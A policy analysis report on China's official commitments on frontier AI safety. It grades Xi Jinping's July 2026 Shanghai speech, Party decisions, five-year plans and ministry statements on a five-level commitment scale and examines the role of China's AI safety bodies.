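# China's official commitments on frontier AI safety and the influence of its AI safety institutes

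## Who makes AI policy in China, and the terms used

Since 2023, China's leaders have spoken publicly about the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Observers disagree about whether these statements commit the leaders to any action. They also disagree about whether China's AI safety institutes, which study such systems and test them for danger, influence government decisions. Answering either question requires knowing who decides what in Beijing, how much weight each kind of official text carries, and what a few Chinese terms mean.

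### Party, cabinet and ministries

The Chinese Communist Party sets policy and the state administers it. *Understanding China's Political System* (Lawrence and Martin, 2012), a guide for the US Congress, describes a Party that controls appointments across the government and the military and leaves daily administration to the State Council. The State Council is the cabinet, which the premier heads and to which the ministries answer. The Politburo, made up of some two dozen senior Party officials, ranks above it. The Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee, led by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, is the highest-ranking body in the country.

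AI falls under the portfolios of several Standing Committee members. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Cai Qi, who ranks fifth, is Xi's chief of staff and works on internet control and national security, while Ding Xuexiang, who ranks sixth, oversees economic planning, public finance and science. Xi has not put the whole AI agenda under one chain of command. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan points out that almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries and agencies below these leaders. The State Council issued the big development plans in 2017 and 2025. The 2025 plan, "AI+", is a programme to spread AI through the economy.

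The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important agency for companies that build AI models. It regulates the internet, data and AI, has written and enforced most of the binding AI rules, and runs the filing process that a generative AI service must pass before launch. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace that Xi used to chair and Cai Qi now chairs, so its warnings can reach top leaders through few layers. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

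Before the CAC took the lead, it played only a marginal role in the 2017 national AI plan, which the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). Since a reorganisation in 2023, the science ministry has served as the office of another Party commission, which Ding chairs. The ministry funds large research projects and advises the leadership on where the science is going, but has been less involved in domestic regulation. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's rules, and its research institutes and standards bodies do much of the technical work behind those rules.

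The planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), influences funding and computing infrastructure. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Beijing never announced this, and outsiders cannot tell how well the coordination works. The visible sign of this role is that, since mid-2023, the NDRC has been listed second among the agencies that sign key AI rules.

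Foreigners mostly hear from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which runs China's AI diplomacy through its arms control department. The Asia Society analysts think it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the NDRC, the CAC or the industry ministry. If they are right, the ministry may be unable to enforce what its diplomats promise about Chinese AI developers. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, enforces network security. The army follows AI through its own channel. As of mid-2026, no Chinese body both specialised in evaluating frontier models and held authority over all these domains. The Asia Society found a similar gap in the US government.

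### The force of official texts

Chinese official texts carry political force, legal force, or both. A decision of the Party's Central Committee sets priorities for every official in the country, but nobody can fine a company for breaching it. A CAC rule has far less political force, but a company that ignores it cannot lawfully launch its chatbot. The table runs roughly from most to least authoritative, with that difference in mind.

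| Text | Who issues it | Force | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee | Highest political authority; directs officials, not firms | Resolution of July 2024 on "oversight systems" for AI safety |
| Five-year plan | National People's Congress, on the Party's proposal | Steers budgets and agencies' agendas | 15th plan, for 2026–2030 |
| Law | National People's Congress or its standing committee | Legally binding; outranks everything below | Amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 |
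| Regulation | State Council; below it, ministries and agencies | Legally binding | Generative AI measures of 2023 |
| National standard | Standards authorities | Often voluntary on paper; regulators can make it a condition | Generative AI safety standard of 2025 |
| Non-binding framework | Standards and expert bodies | Guidance; may preview standards | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 |
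| Diplomatic initiative | Central government, usually through the foreign ministry | No legal force at home | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 |
| Speech | One leader | Depends on the speaker and on publication | Xi's call for a world AI organisation, November 2025 |
| Readout | One side of a meeting | A summary; the issuer chooses what to leave out | Politburo study session on AI, April 2025 |

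Central Committee documents outrank leaders' speeches because of what Lawrence and Martin call a document-based culture. Papers circulate among officials and collect signatures, so a text approved by the Central Committee represents agreement across the leadership, while a speech represents one person. For the same reason, the published version of a speech outranks what the leader said aloud. When then-premier Wen Jiabao told foreign journalists his ideas for political reform, Chinese state media did not report the substance, and his remarks had little effect in China. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on research by the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, Kwan Yee Ng applies this reasoning to the July 2024 resolution. The resolution came from a plenum, a full meeting of the Central Committee held once or twice a year to set the country's direction, and Ng counts it among the strongest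 public signs that the top leadership worries about AI safety.

Lawrence and Martin wrote in 2012, just before Xi took over from a more collective leadership, and Xi's own words probably count for more than their scheme allows. The public knows what Xi said about AI risk at the April 2025 Politburo study session through a readout, the lowest-ranked text in the table. But a readout can be a good preview of a more authoritative text. Eleven months later, the five-year plan included passages on risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response that closely mirror Xi's remarks, as the newsletter AI Safety in China noted in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

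Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in China Daily's English text, laws outrank State Council regulations, which outrank the rules of ministries and agencies. English-language writers usually call the CAC's AI measures "regulations", but they are agency rules. Article 91 bars such rules from adding to anyone's obligations or to the agency's own powers unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order provides the grounds. A CAC rule requiring developers to test for frontier risks would therefore need such grounds. China has no general AI law, and in March 2026 AI Safety in China saw no sign that one was imminent.

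Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law covers AI. It sets out what the state will support and strengthen, but gives AI developers no specific duty that they could breach. The same amendment raised the top fine for operators of critical infrastructure tenfold, to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million), as the Library of Congress reported in *China* (2026), but those fines apply to ordinary cybersecurity duties.

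Standards run the other way. Ng describes them as voluntary, yet a generative AI service has to satisfy the CAC before it can open to the public, and the CAC judges it largely by those standards. How strictly is another matter. CSET, introducing its translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, doubted that the more stringent parts were enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models. (CSET is a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.)

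### Anquan: safety, security and content

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, a proposal to Chinese engineers from Wuhan University, Zhao (2026) borrows a way to separate the two. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that misjudges a pedestrian because of poor vision software has a safety problem. If a hacker steers the car off the road, a security problem has caused a safety problem. Zhao wants engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use another word, 安保 (*anbao*), for security. Policy writers don't make this distinction, and they use *anquan* constantly. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) builds a word network from Chinese AI policy texts, and *anquan* is its most connected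 term, ahead of "artificial intelligence".

Article 20 commits the state, among other things, to strengthening 安全监管 (*anquan jianguan*), which the law firm HSF Kramer translates as "safety supervision" and Chambers' *Key Points of China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments* translates as "security supervision". The Chinese wording does not settle which is meant, and the choice affects which risks officials would focus on. If it means "safety", they would look at the harm a model might do, including harm its makers never intended, and someone worried about loss of control could cite the article as a mandate. That person would find little to use in it if it means "security", because the concern would then be hackers, data thieves and hostile states.

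The Party gives *anquan* a further meaning. Decoding China, a glossary, explains in its entry *Security* that the primary goal of national security (国家安全) is to protect and strengthen the Party's hold on power. On that view, a chatbot that criticises the Party is an *anquan* problem, and for several years Chinese AI rules mainly addressed problems of this kind.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) examines the three most important sets of rules: the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media), and the 2023 rules on generative AI, then still in draft. Information control was a central goal of all three. The 2021 rules grew out of a 2017 Party backlash against the news apps of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, because their algorithms decided what people read and so weakened the Party's control over the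 public agenda. Under these rules, providers had to "uphold mainstream value orientations", enter any algorithm that could sway public opinion in a government registry, and file a self-assessment of its *anquan*. The 2022 rules required synthetic content to follow "the correct political direction". The 2023 draft required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that chatbots may be unable to meet, and the CAC softened the final version considerably. Regulators also added protections for groups such as delivery workers on algorithmic schedules and shoppers facing price discrimination. None of the three sets addressed AI systems that escape control.

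*How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) identifies 31 risks that developers must guard against under the later technical standard for generative AI, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two recommended none and praised government policy instead. A single question is weak evidence, but the standard itself shows that "safety" covers political content. A companion draft on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, is more explicit. CSET, which translated it, observed that its definition of safety and security includes censorship of criticism of Party rule.

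Analysts disagree about how far this has changed. Sheehan thinks that over roughly the two years to mid-2026 the CAC and the bodies under it widened their attention to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of human control. Ng adds that regulators who came to fear AI-designed pathogens could ask for a biological weapons assessment in the self-assessment that developers already file. The China Media Project replies that political control still comes first, and that foreigners who hear "AI safety" from a Chinese official tend to supply their own meaning. These views can both be right, because regulators can pay attention to more risks while still putting political control first. The phrase "AI safety" in a Chinese document is therefore weak evidence of concern about frontier AI unless the document names the risk.

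### Controllable, frontier risk and loss of control

Frontier risk here means large-scale harm from frontier AI, chiefly loss of control and help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), means that an AI system acts outside human control in a way people cannot readily reverse. The official English translation of Framework 2.0, the non-binding document from September 2025, also uses "loss of control" for a different danger, knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons getting into the wrong hands. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that, to address loss of control over AI systems, the framework's drafters wanted humans to keep the final decision and suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

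The opposite of *shikong* is 可控 (*kekong*), "controllable". An expert committee under the science ministry put it beside *anquan* in its 2019 AI principles, and officials have paired the two words ever since. The term doesn't specify who is in control. In March 2026 the industry minister told reporters that AI must "remain under the control of people", which is close to what a safety researcher would mean. Sheehan and Singer suggest that for the Party, an AI system that escapes human control has also escaped the Party's control. In the stock phrase 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), "self-reliant and controllable", the word refers to chips and software that no foreign supplier can cut off. Counting every use of "controllable" in Chinese AI policy as a concern about AI escaping human control would therefore greatly overstate how often that concern appears.

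### Safety institutes and the Shanghai conference

An AI safety institute is a government-run or government-backed body that studies, tests or advises on AI risks. Britain announced the first in November 2023 and changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. In Chinese, the same word, *anquan*, can mean either. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* groups the work of the British and American institutes into technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation, and matches each function to existing Chinese organisations, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the standards committee TC260. Since February 2025, China has also had a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), as its counterpart to the foreign institutes.

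Many of these organisations meet foreign researchers and officials at the World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every July. WAIC combines a trade fair with a high-level meeting on global AI governance. The government uses it to launch diplomatic texts, such as the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released on 26 July 2025.

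## What makes a leader's statement a commitment

A commitment is a public statement that binds the speaker to an action, and others must be able to tell whether it was carried out. A leader usually speaks for a government, so the government may be the one that has to act. A statement can be a commitment even if the leader has no intention of keeping it. Worrying about a danger, however seriously, does not by itself commit a leader to anything.

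Warnings, aims, forecasts and proposals are easily mistaken for commitments. A warning describes a danger, for instance that AI could slip out of human control. An aim describes an outcome the speaker wants, such as AI that always stays under control, but doesn't specify what anyone will do to achieve it. A minister who forecasts an AI law within two years is mistaken if none appears, but he breaks his word only if he promised to act, for instance by submitting a draft in that time, and didn't. A proposal describes an action, sometimes in detail, but one for other people to carry out.

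Researchers who check whether governments keep their summit promises use much the same definition. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), written at the University of Toronto, covers the summits of the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies. Coders accept a statement only if it is discrete (a separate action or goal), precise, politically binding, about the future, and agreed by the members who will have to act. They reject general aspirations, and goals such as "peace" or "prosperity" when these stand alone. "Pledge" and "agree" qualify, "welcome" and "urge" do not, and "promote" and "should" depend on the context. "We should" can count as a commitment, but "All states should" cannot, because it assigns the action to others. A speech by one leader involves no collective agreement, so the test of agreement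 becomes whether he binds his own government.

International law is stricter. Under the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), a head of state can legally bind their country with a speech alone, but only if the speech is public, shows an intention to be bound, and uses "clear and specific terms". If the scope of the promise is in doubt, it is interpreted narrowly. In the best-known case, the French president and his ministers announced in 1974 that France would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They did so in a communiqué, a letter, a press conference and a speech at the United Nations, among other places, and the International Court of Justice held that these statements together bound France. In two cases in 1986, the court found no sign that other governments had intended their declarations to be legally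 binding.

As China's president, Xi Jinping has the authority to make a legally binding declaration, but hardly anyone would argue that he has made one about AI safety. A political commitment doesn't need to be legally binding, but it makes sense to expect specific terms from it too, because nobody can rely on a promise too vague to break. The French case is also a reason not to judge a speech in isolation, since the International Law Commission observes that perhaps none of the French statements would have been binding by itself. Repetition can show that a government is serious about an idea, but it doesn't add an agency or a date if none of the statements contains one.

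### Five levels

The commitment scale in the table was created for this report, and neither Chinese officials nor the Toronto researchers use it. The examples are invented, and all concern the same subject so that only the level of commitment differs.

| Level | Deciding question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Names a risk | Does the speaker identify a danger? | "AI could escape human control." |
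| 2. States an aim | Does he describe the outcome he wants? | "AI must stay under human control." |
| 3. Names a measure | Does he name a means that someone could go and look for? | "We will set up a system to monitor advanced AI." |
| 4. Says who does what by when | Could an outsider tell, on a known date, whether the named party has done it? | "By the end of 2027 the CAC will test every new frontier model before release." |
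| 5. Adds outside checking or a penalty | Does someone else verify the result, or does failure cost something? | "Independent experts will publish the results, and no untested model may launch." |

The level reflects how much detail a statement contains. A detailed statement may still not bind the speaker, because anyone can propose a precise timetable for somebody else. Statements at levels 1 and 2 are never commitments. A level 3 statement is a weak commitment if the speaker takes on the measure himself. Outsiders could recognise the monitoring system once it existed, but they could call it overdue only if the statement gave a date, as level 4 statements do.

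Grading official language takes judgement, and two careful readers may differ by a level. But people can grade the wording of Chinese official texts fairly consistently if they work from explicit rules. In *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025) had three coders sort paragraphs from Chinese laws, regulations and ministerial rules by how firmly each one instructs officials. The coders' agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.86 after three months of training with a written codebook, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

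A high level also doesn't guarantee that a commitment will be kept. The Global Governance Program compared G7 promises to do more than before with weaker promises, such as those to continue existing work. Among the commitments it assessed from the 1996 summit, average compliance was 78 per cent for the stronger ones and 60 per cent for the weaker ones. For the 2025 summit the manual reports 78 and 35 per cent, but the 35 appears to include a penalty that halves the scores of weak commitments. Working back from the average of 75 per cent for all 20 commitments gives about 70 per cent for the weaker ones before the penalty. G7 members therefore complied somewhat better with the stronger promises, but the two samples are small and the governments are very unlike China's. The main reason to prefer level 4 to level 2 is that outsiders can find out whether the commitment was kept.

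### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi's keynote at WAIC is a hard case because he talked about human control, monitoring systems and loss of control, but made firm promises about something else. It was his first time speaking at the conference in person, and the audience included the UN secretary-general and several foreign leaders. The government published the full text in Chinese and English as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), so readers don't have to depend on a readout. According to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, the speech was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

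In the first part of the speech, Xi made four points about what "all countries should" do. In the second, he described what China had done and announced what it would do next. His main passage on safety is in the first part, so it addresses all countries rather than China specifically.

| Passage | Who is to act | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI always under human control | All countries | 2 |
| Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response | All countries | 3 |
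| Keep improving China's AI laws, norms and ethical principles | China | 3, weakly |
| Measures to forestall loss of control | Nobody named | 2 |
| 5,000 AI training places in five years | China | 4 |
| AI weather-warning system in 30 countries in five years | China | 4 |

In saying that AI should be 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control"), Xi stated an aim but did not promise any action. If an AI system escaped human control, the aim would have failed, but nobody could point to a promised action that Xi had not taken.

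Xi went further on monitoring. He called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, repeating a formula from the April 2025 Politburo study session. Each of these either exists or doesn't, which puts the sentence at level 3. He didn't say which agency would run them, when they would start, which AI systems they would cover or what would count as an emergency. The Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject, as is common in official prose, and the translators supplied "we". Since Xi had just introduced his points as advice to all countries, "we" most naturally means the whole world. That includes China, so the sentence implies that China will build such systems. But Xi didn't promise this outright, and calling it a commitment would stretch the definition.

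Later in the speech, Xi said that China was continuously improving its laws, policies, norms and ethical principles so that AI stays controllable. This is the closest the speech comes to a safety commitment by the Chinese government, but it is weak because Xi described work already under way and named no particular law. The Toronto coders would count a promise to continue as a commitment, but they would put it in their less binding group.

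The sentence on loss of control comes just before the end. In the official English, "we must" ensure that AI develops for the good of humanity and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xi named a risk and an aim, but no measure. "Refine" suggests that some measures already exist, and Xi might have meant the "circuit breakers" in Framework 2.0 or something else. In the slightly different Chinese wording, the faster AI advances, the more promptly (及时) people must improve the measures. This principle is sensible, but it gives no way to tell when an improvement is late.

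The official summaries leave out the sentence on loss of control. The English readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), mentions the monitoring systems and the training places but omits that sentence. The Chinese readout goes straight from the weather-warning system to Xi's closing offer of cooperation. The overseas edition of the *People's Daily* printed the full speech the next day as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026), so the sentence was not hidden, but whoever shortened the speech thought readers could do without it.

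Xi introduced the development pledges with "I hereby announce" (我宣布). He said that over the next five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, and bring its AI weather-warning system, MAZU, into use in 30 countries. Both pledges reach level 4 because anyone who can get the figures will be able to tell by mid-2031 whether China has kept them. He also promised AI cooperation centres with six groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, but didn't say how many centres.

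Even the pledges with numbers could be counted generously. A place could mean a degree course or a one-week seminar, and Xi gave no starting figure for MAZU, so countries that already used it might count towards the 30. He also didn't invite anyone to check, and without a check or a penalty the pledges stay below level 5.

The subject and the audience explain part of the contrast. Training places are easy to count, unlike control over AI, and Xi was courting developing countries, which have more use for courses and weather warnings than for a deadline binding a Chinese regulator. But he could still have named a year for China's AI law or an agency to run the warning system, and outsiders could have checked either as easily as 5,000 training places.

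### Where the Chinese and English differ

The monitoring sentence sounds firmer in English than in Chinese. In the English version that the state news agency Xinhua released (Xi 2026, *Full text*), countries should "put in place" the four systems. The Chinese verb phrase is 推动构建 (*tuidong goujian*), "promote the building of". A government may be able to satisfy the Chinese wording by holding meetings about a system, even if none is ever built. The chair's statement from the same conference, which the *People's Daily* printed beside the speech, has 积极推动构建, "actively promote the building of".

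The verb 推动 should not be given too much weight. Xi used it elsewhere in the speech, and the translators rendered it differently each time. China "promoted" the adoption of a UN resolution, and in the weather pledge it will "enable" 30 countries to use MAZU. Both results depend partly on other governments, as does a worldwide system of AI monitoring. The weather pledge reaches level 4 despite the soft verb because it has a number and a date. The monitoring sentence has neither, so it would stay at level 3 even with the hard English verb.

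The other difference is in emphasis. In Chinese, Xi said that China always insists on 发展和安全并重, "equal weight to development and security" (*anquan* again, so "safety" is just as possible). In English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". An English reader would think that safety gets special stress, while a Chinese official reads that it gets the same weight as development, a phrase they will have heard many times before. The same sentence ends with a promise to make AI 安全、可靠、可控. The middle word means "reliable", but the official English is "safe, secure and controllable", which translates *anquan* as two words and omits reliability.

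Some of the translators' choices make the speech sound more concerned with AI safety, but at least one makes it sound less concerned. When Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions, the official English version used "security". The newsletter Sinocism's independent translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), uses "safety", which fits better with a question about what algorithms might do.

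Foreign governments can fairly hold Beijing to the English version, since Beijing published it. But the officials who would have to build a warning system work from the Chinese version, so predictions of what they will do should start with that version.

### Direction from the top, detail from the ministries

People who study Chinese politics may object to judging the general secretary's statements by the detail expected of a ministry, because Chinese leaders set a direction and leave the ministries to decide which agencies are responsible and set budgets and dates. Sun and colleagues build on the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang's theory that the central authorities deliberately mix clear and ambiguous instructions so that lower officials can improvise within limits. A level 2 sentence from Xi may therefore set more people to work than a level 4 sentence from a vice-minister.

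I think the objection is right about how the system works. It doesn't turn an aim into a commitment, but it does mean that a low grade is poor evidence that nothing will follow. Still, Beijing can be exact when the leadership wants something badly enough and knows how to measure it. In the scheme Sun and colleagues use, the firmest instruction amounts to "Yes, you must", and their example is a target that will determine officials' performance ratings. In 2011 the State Council capped national water use at 670 billion cubic metres a year, divided the total into quotas by region and industry, and made compliance part of officials' evaluations. That would be level 5 on the scale here. For frontier AI, the leadership may lack the will, or it may not yet know what to measure.

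A later document from a body with power over developers, such as the CAC, would be evidence that the speech influenced officials if it repeated Xi's wording and added what he left out: an operator for the warning system, a deadline, a budget, or a duty to test. The work should also be absent from plans made before July 2026, because otherwise the agency may have just continued what it was already doing and quoted Xi. The evidence would be stronger still if the new measures set someone back, for example if a developer had to delay a popular model because it failed a new test. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

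In the first two weeks, Chinese officials took several steps that don't meet this standard. On the day of the speech, the NDRC, the planning ministry, published a plan with eight initiatives, one of them on AI safety governance, according to LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026). Officials must have drafted the plan beforehand, so the speech can't have prompted it, although both may come from the same decision higher up. Later that month, the industry minister, Li Lecheng, recited Xi's four points after a meeting of Asia-Pacific digital and AI ministers, according to China Electronics News (2026). Chinese ministers routinely quote Xi and risk nothing by doing so. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) lists a July Politburo meeting's call to improve the AI governance system among the month's regulatory news, but the call only states another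 aim.

At a press conference on 31 July, the NDRC pledged to "establish and improve" systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026), a financial news service. Xi had listed the same systems, but the NDRC dropped his word "promote" and spoke, as a Chinese agency, about China's own work. This is a level 3 commitment and is firmer than anything Xi offered on safety. The NDRC also said it would speed up the AI law.

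It is doubtful that the speech caused any of this. MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026) ties the announcements to the five-year plan, which already echoed Xi's formula. Before Xi spoke, the cabinet had also put the AI law on its list for the year, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* reports. Xi's words may well have influenced the NDRC, but if so, they were probably those he used at the Politburo session in April 2025.

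Those words took eleven months to move from a readout into the five-year plan. If the next step takes about as long, the government will probably name an agency to run the warning system and set a launch date in early 2027. This estimate is rough because building the system is harder than writing it into a plan. If ministries are still promising to "establish and improve" it a year or two after that, the argument that ministries fill in the detail will look much weaker.

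## What Party and state documents tell officials at home

The Central Committee instructed Chinese officials to regulate AI safety two years before Xi spoke in Shanghai. Such instructions are a better guide to what the leadership wants done than speeches to foreigners, because they are addressed to the officials who would have to carry them out.

In October 2018, Xi told a Politburo study session (a closed lecture followed by his own remarks) that China should study and prevent AI's potential risks and keep AI 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"). The *People's Daily* was still printing that sentence in June 2026. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo asked officials to pay attention to artificial general intelligence and to preventing risks. Both statements are aims, at level 2 on the commitment scale.

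### The Third Plenum decision

The July 2024 decision contains more than 300 reform measures in 60 numbered paragraphs. The one on AI safety comes at the end of paragraph 51 and is twelve characters long: 建立人工智能安全监管制度, "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

The phrase contains the same ambiguous 安全监管 as the Cybersecurity Law, but here the surrounding text favours "safety". Paragraph 51 is about public safety, and its other subjects include workplace accidents, food, medicines and biosafety, where regulation aims to protect people from harm. However, the sentence that mentions AI also mentions cybersecurity, so the drafters may have had both safety and security in mind.

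The Central Committee dealt with chatbots in paragraph 40 of the decision, in the part on culture, where it promised to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence". The sentences before and after that one concern online public opinion and the governance of cyberspace. Since the decision already covered political content there, paragraph 51 was probably meant to cover other dangers too, but it doesn't name any.

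It doesn't name an agency either. The Central Committee did set a deadline for all the reforms in the decision: 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic. This brings the measure close to level 4, but I would still put it at level 3, because "a supervision and regulation system" is so broad that Beijing could declare the existing filing process for chatbots to be one.

The official study guide to the decision, written for Party members, explains the reasons more fully. It says that AI bears on the fate of humanity, that regulators should act before harm occurs, and that China should not pursue growth at the expense of safety. This is strong language for a Party text, and it makes the clause harder to dismiss as a routine mention of chatbots. But the guide does not set a deadline or name a body to carry out the instruction.

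After the previous big reform plenum, in 2013, the leadership drew up a schedule for 336 measures, with the expected product and timing of each, and did not publish it in full. If it did the same in 2024, some agency probably already has a deadline for AI safety. That deadline would matter a great deal for predicting what China will do, but it would not make the public statement a firmer commitment, because nobody outside could tell whether the agency had missed it.

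Other brief promises in the same decision became policy quickly. The Central Committee said it would gradually raise the retirement age, introduce childbirth subsidies and replace a fee on water use with a tax. The legislature passed the retirement change two months later, the water tax went nationwide in December 2024, and the subsidies began in 2025. AI safety has moved more slowly. It was given an article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan points out is the first in that law devoted to AI. The comparison is a little unfair, because officials had debated the retirement age for a decade and had tested the water tax in several provinces. Still, it shows that ministries can act on a promise of a dozen Chinese characters when they know what to put in place.

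### AI joins the list of national emergencies

In February 2025 the Central Committee and the State Council issued a new national emergency response plan, replacing one that was almost twenty years old. It lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. This is only a level 1 statement about AI, because it identifies a source of danger without describing an AI emergency or specifying who would lead the response. But the plan is a framework for all levels of government, and agencies write more specialised plans under it that are supposed to specify who leads the response to each kind of emergency.

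Emergency planning was also the source of the terms Xi later used for AI. The Third Plenum decision, in its paragraph on health care, promises better monitoring and early warning of disease, followed by risk assessment, testing and emergency response. These terms have definite meanings in public health, where hospitals report cases, officials watch for unusual numbers, and an alert triggers measures prepared in advance.

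Nobody has yet said publicly what the equivalent of a case report would be for frontier AI. It could be an accident at a company, a dangerous test result, or a criminal attack using a model. "Monitoring, warning and response" is arguably a stock phrase that Chinese officials attach to floods, epidemics and now AI. Its familiarity helps, though, because officials who have run such systems for other dangers would know what to ask for.

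### The study session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on "strengthening AI development and regulation". Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. According to the readout, Xi then said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges". The Chinese text uses slightly different words for the two, calling the opportunities 前所未有 ("never before seen") and the risks 前所未遇 ("never before encountered").

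He went on to say that officials should step up work on laws, policies, rules for using AI and ethical principles, and should 构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系, "build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response". The sentence ends by repeating word for word the aim from seven years earlier, in 2018, that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable. Xi had now added means of reaching that aim, which raises the statement from level 2 to level 3. He did not specify the risks, assign the work to anyone or set a date.

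Xi says simply "build" here, but he softened this by adding "promote" when he repeated the formula in Shanghai. He was instructing people who answer to him, not advising other governments as he was in Shanghai.

Safety takes up one paragraph of the readout. Most of the rest is about development and is more specific. Xi named the technologies he wanted, including high-end chips and basic software, and the policy tools for getting them: intellectual property, taxes, government procurement and access to public facilities. He also wanted AI education at every stage of schooling. The official headline mentions self-reliance and an emphasis on applications, and its closest reference to safety is the phrase "healthy and orderly" development.

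### From the readout to the five-year plan

Xi's formula appeared in a State Council document within four months. The "AI+" opinion of August 2025 directs officials to 建立健全 ("establish and improve") systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The NDRC's pledge of July 2026 repeated this instruction.

*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists the opinion's six domains as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Safety appears last among eight supporting capacities, after others such as computing power, data and talent, and is not a domain itself. The risks the opinion names are opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination, none of which is a frontier risk in the sense used here.

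The State Council wanted new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, and it told the NDRC to coordinate the programme. In the same document, it set no date for the warning system and named no separate body to run it. This is the clearest case in the domestic record of the leadership writing at level 4 about development and level 3 about safety. CAICT, a state research institute that supports the programme, argues for building a "safety core" into the "flywheel" of development, but its reason is that industry cannot keep growing without one.

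In October 2025 the Central Committee published its Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of industrial applications of AI. On governance, the document repeated the part of Xi's sentence about laws, policies, rules and ethics but omitted the part about monitoring, warning and response. Its section on national security lists ten emerging fields in which the state should build up its capacity. AI is third, between data and biology, and the list also includes the deep sea and the polar regions.

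The plan that the legislature adopted in March 2026 restored the missing half, which gave the whole formula the authority of a national plan. The October Recommendations may have left that half out only because their format is shorter. The plan does not specify who will run the systems. Their only deadline is the plan's end date, 2030, and it is loose because officials can always carry unfinished work into the next plan.

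### The state security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described the dangers in far more detail in September 2026. His article appeared in a magazine published by the CAC, and Caixin tied it to the five-year plan's reforms of the national security system. Chen called for China to move faster in creating a system to prevent and control AI security risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) also reported this call for readers abroad. The call is at level 3, with no agency or date attached.

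The Chinese text of Chen's article lists six risks:

- hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours;
- AI that finds software flaws and carries out cyberattacks;
- foreign spies using AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leaking data to foreign AI products;
- countries with a technological lead using export controls and closed systems to hold others back;
- strain on society and the law, from biased algorithms to unclear responsibility for automated decisions;
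- the transformation of warfare.

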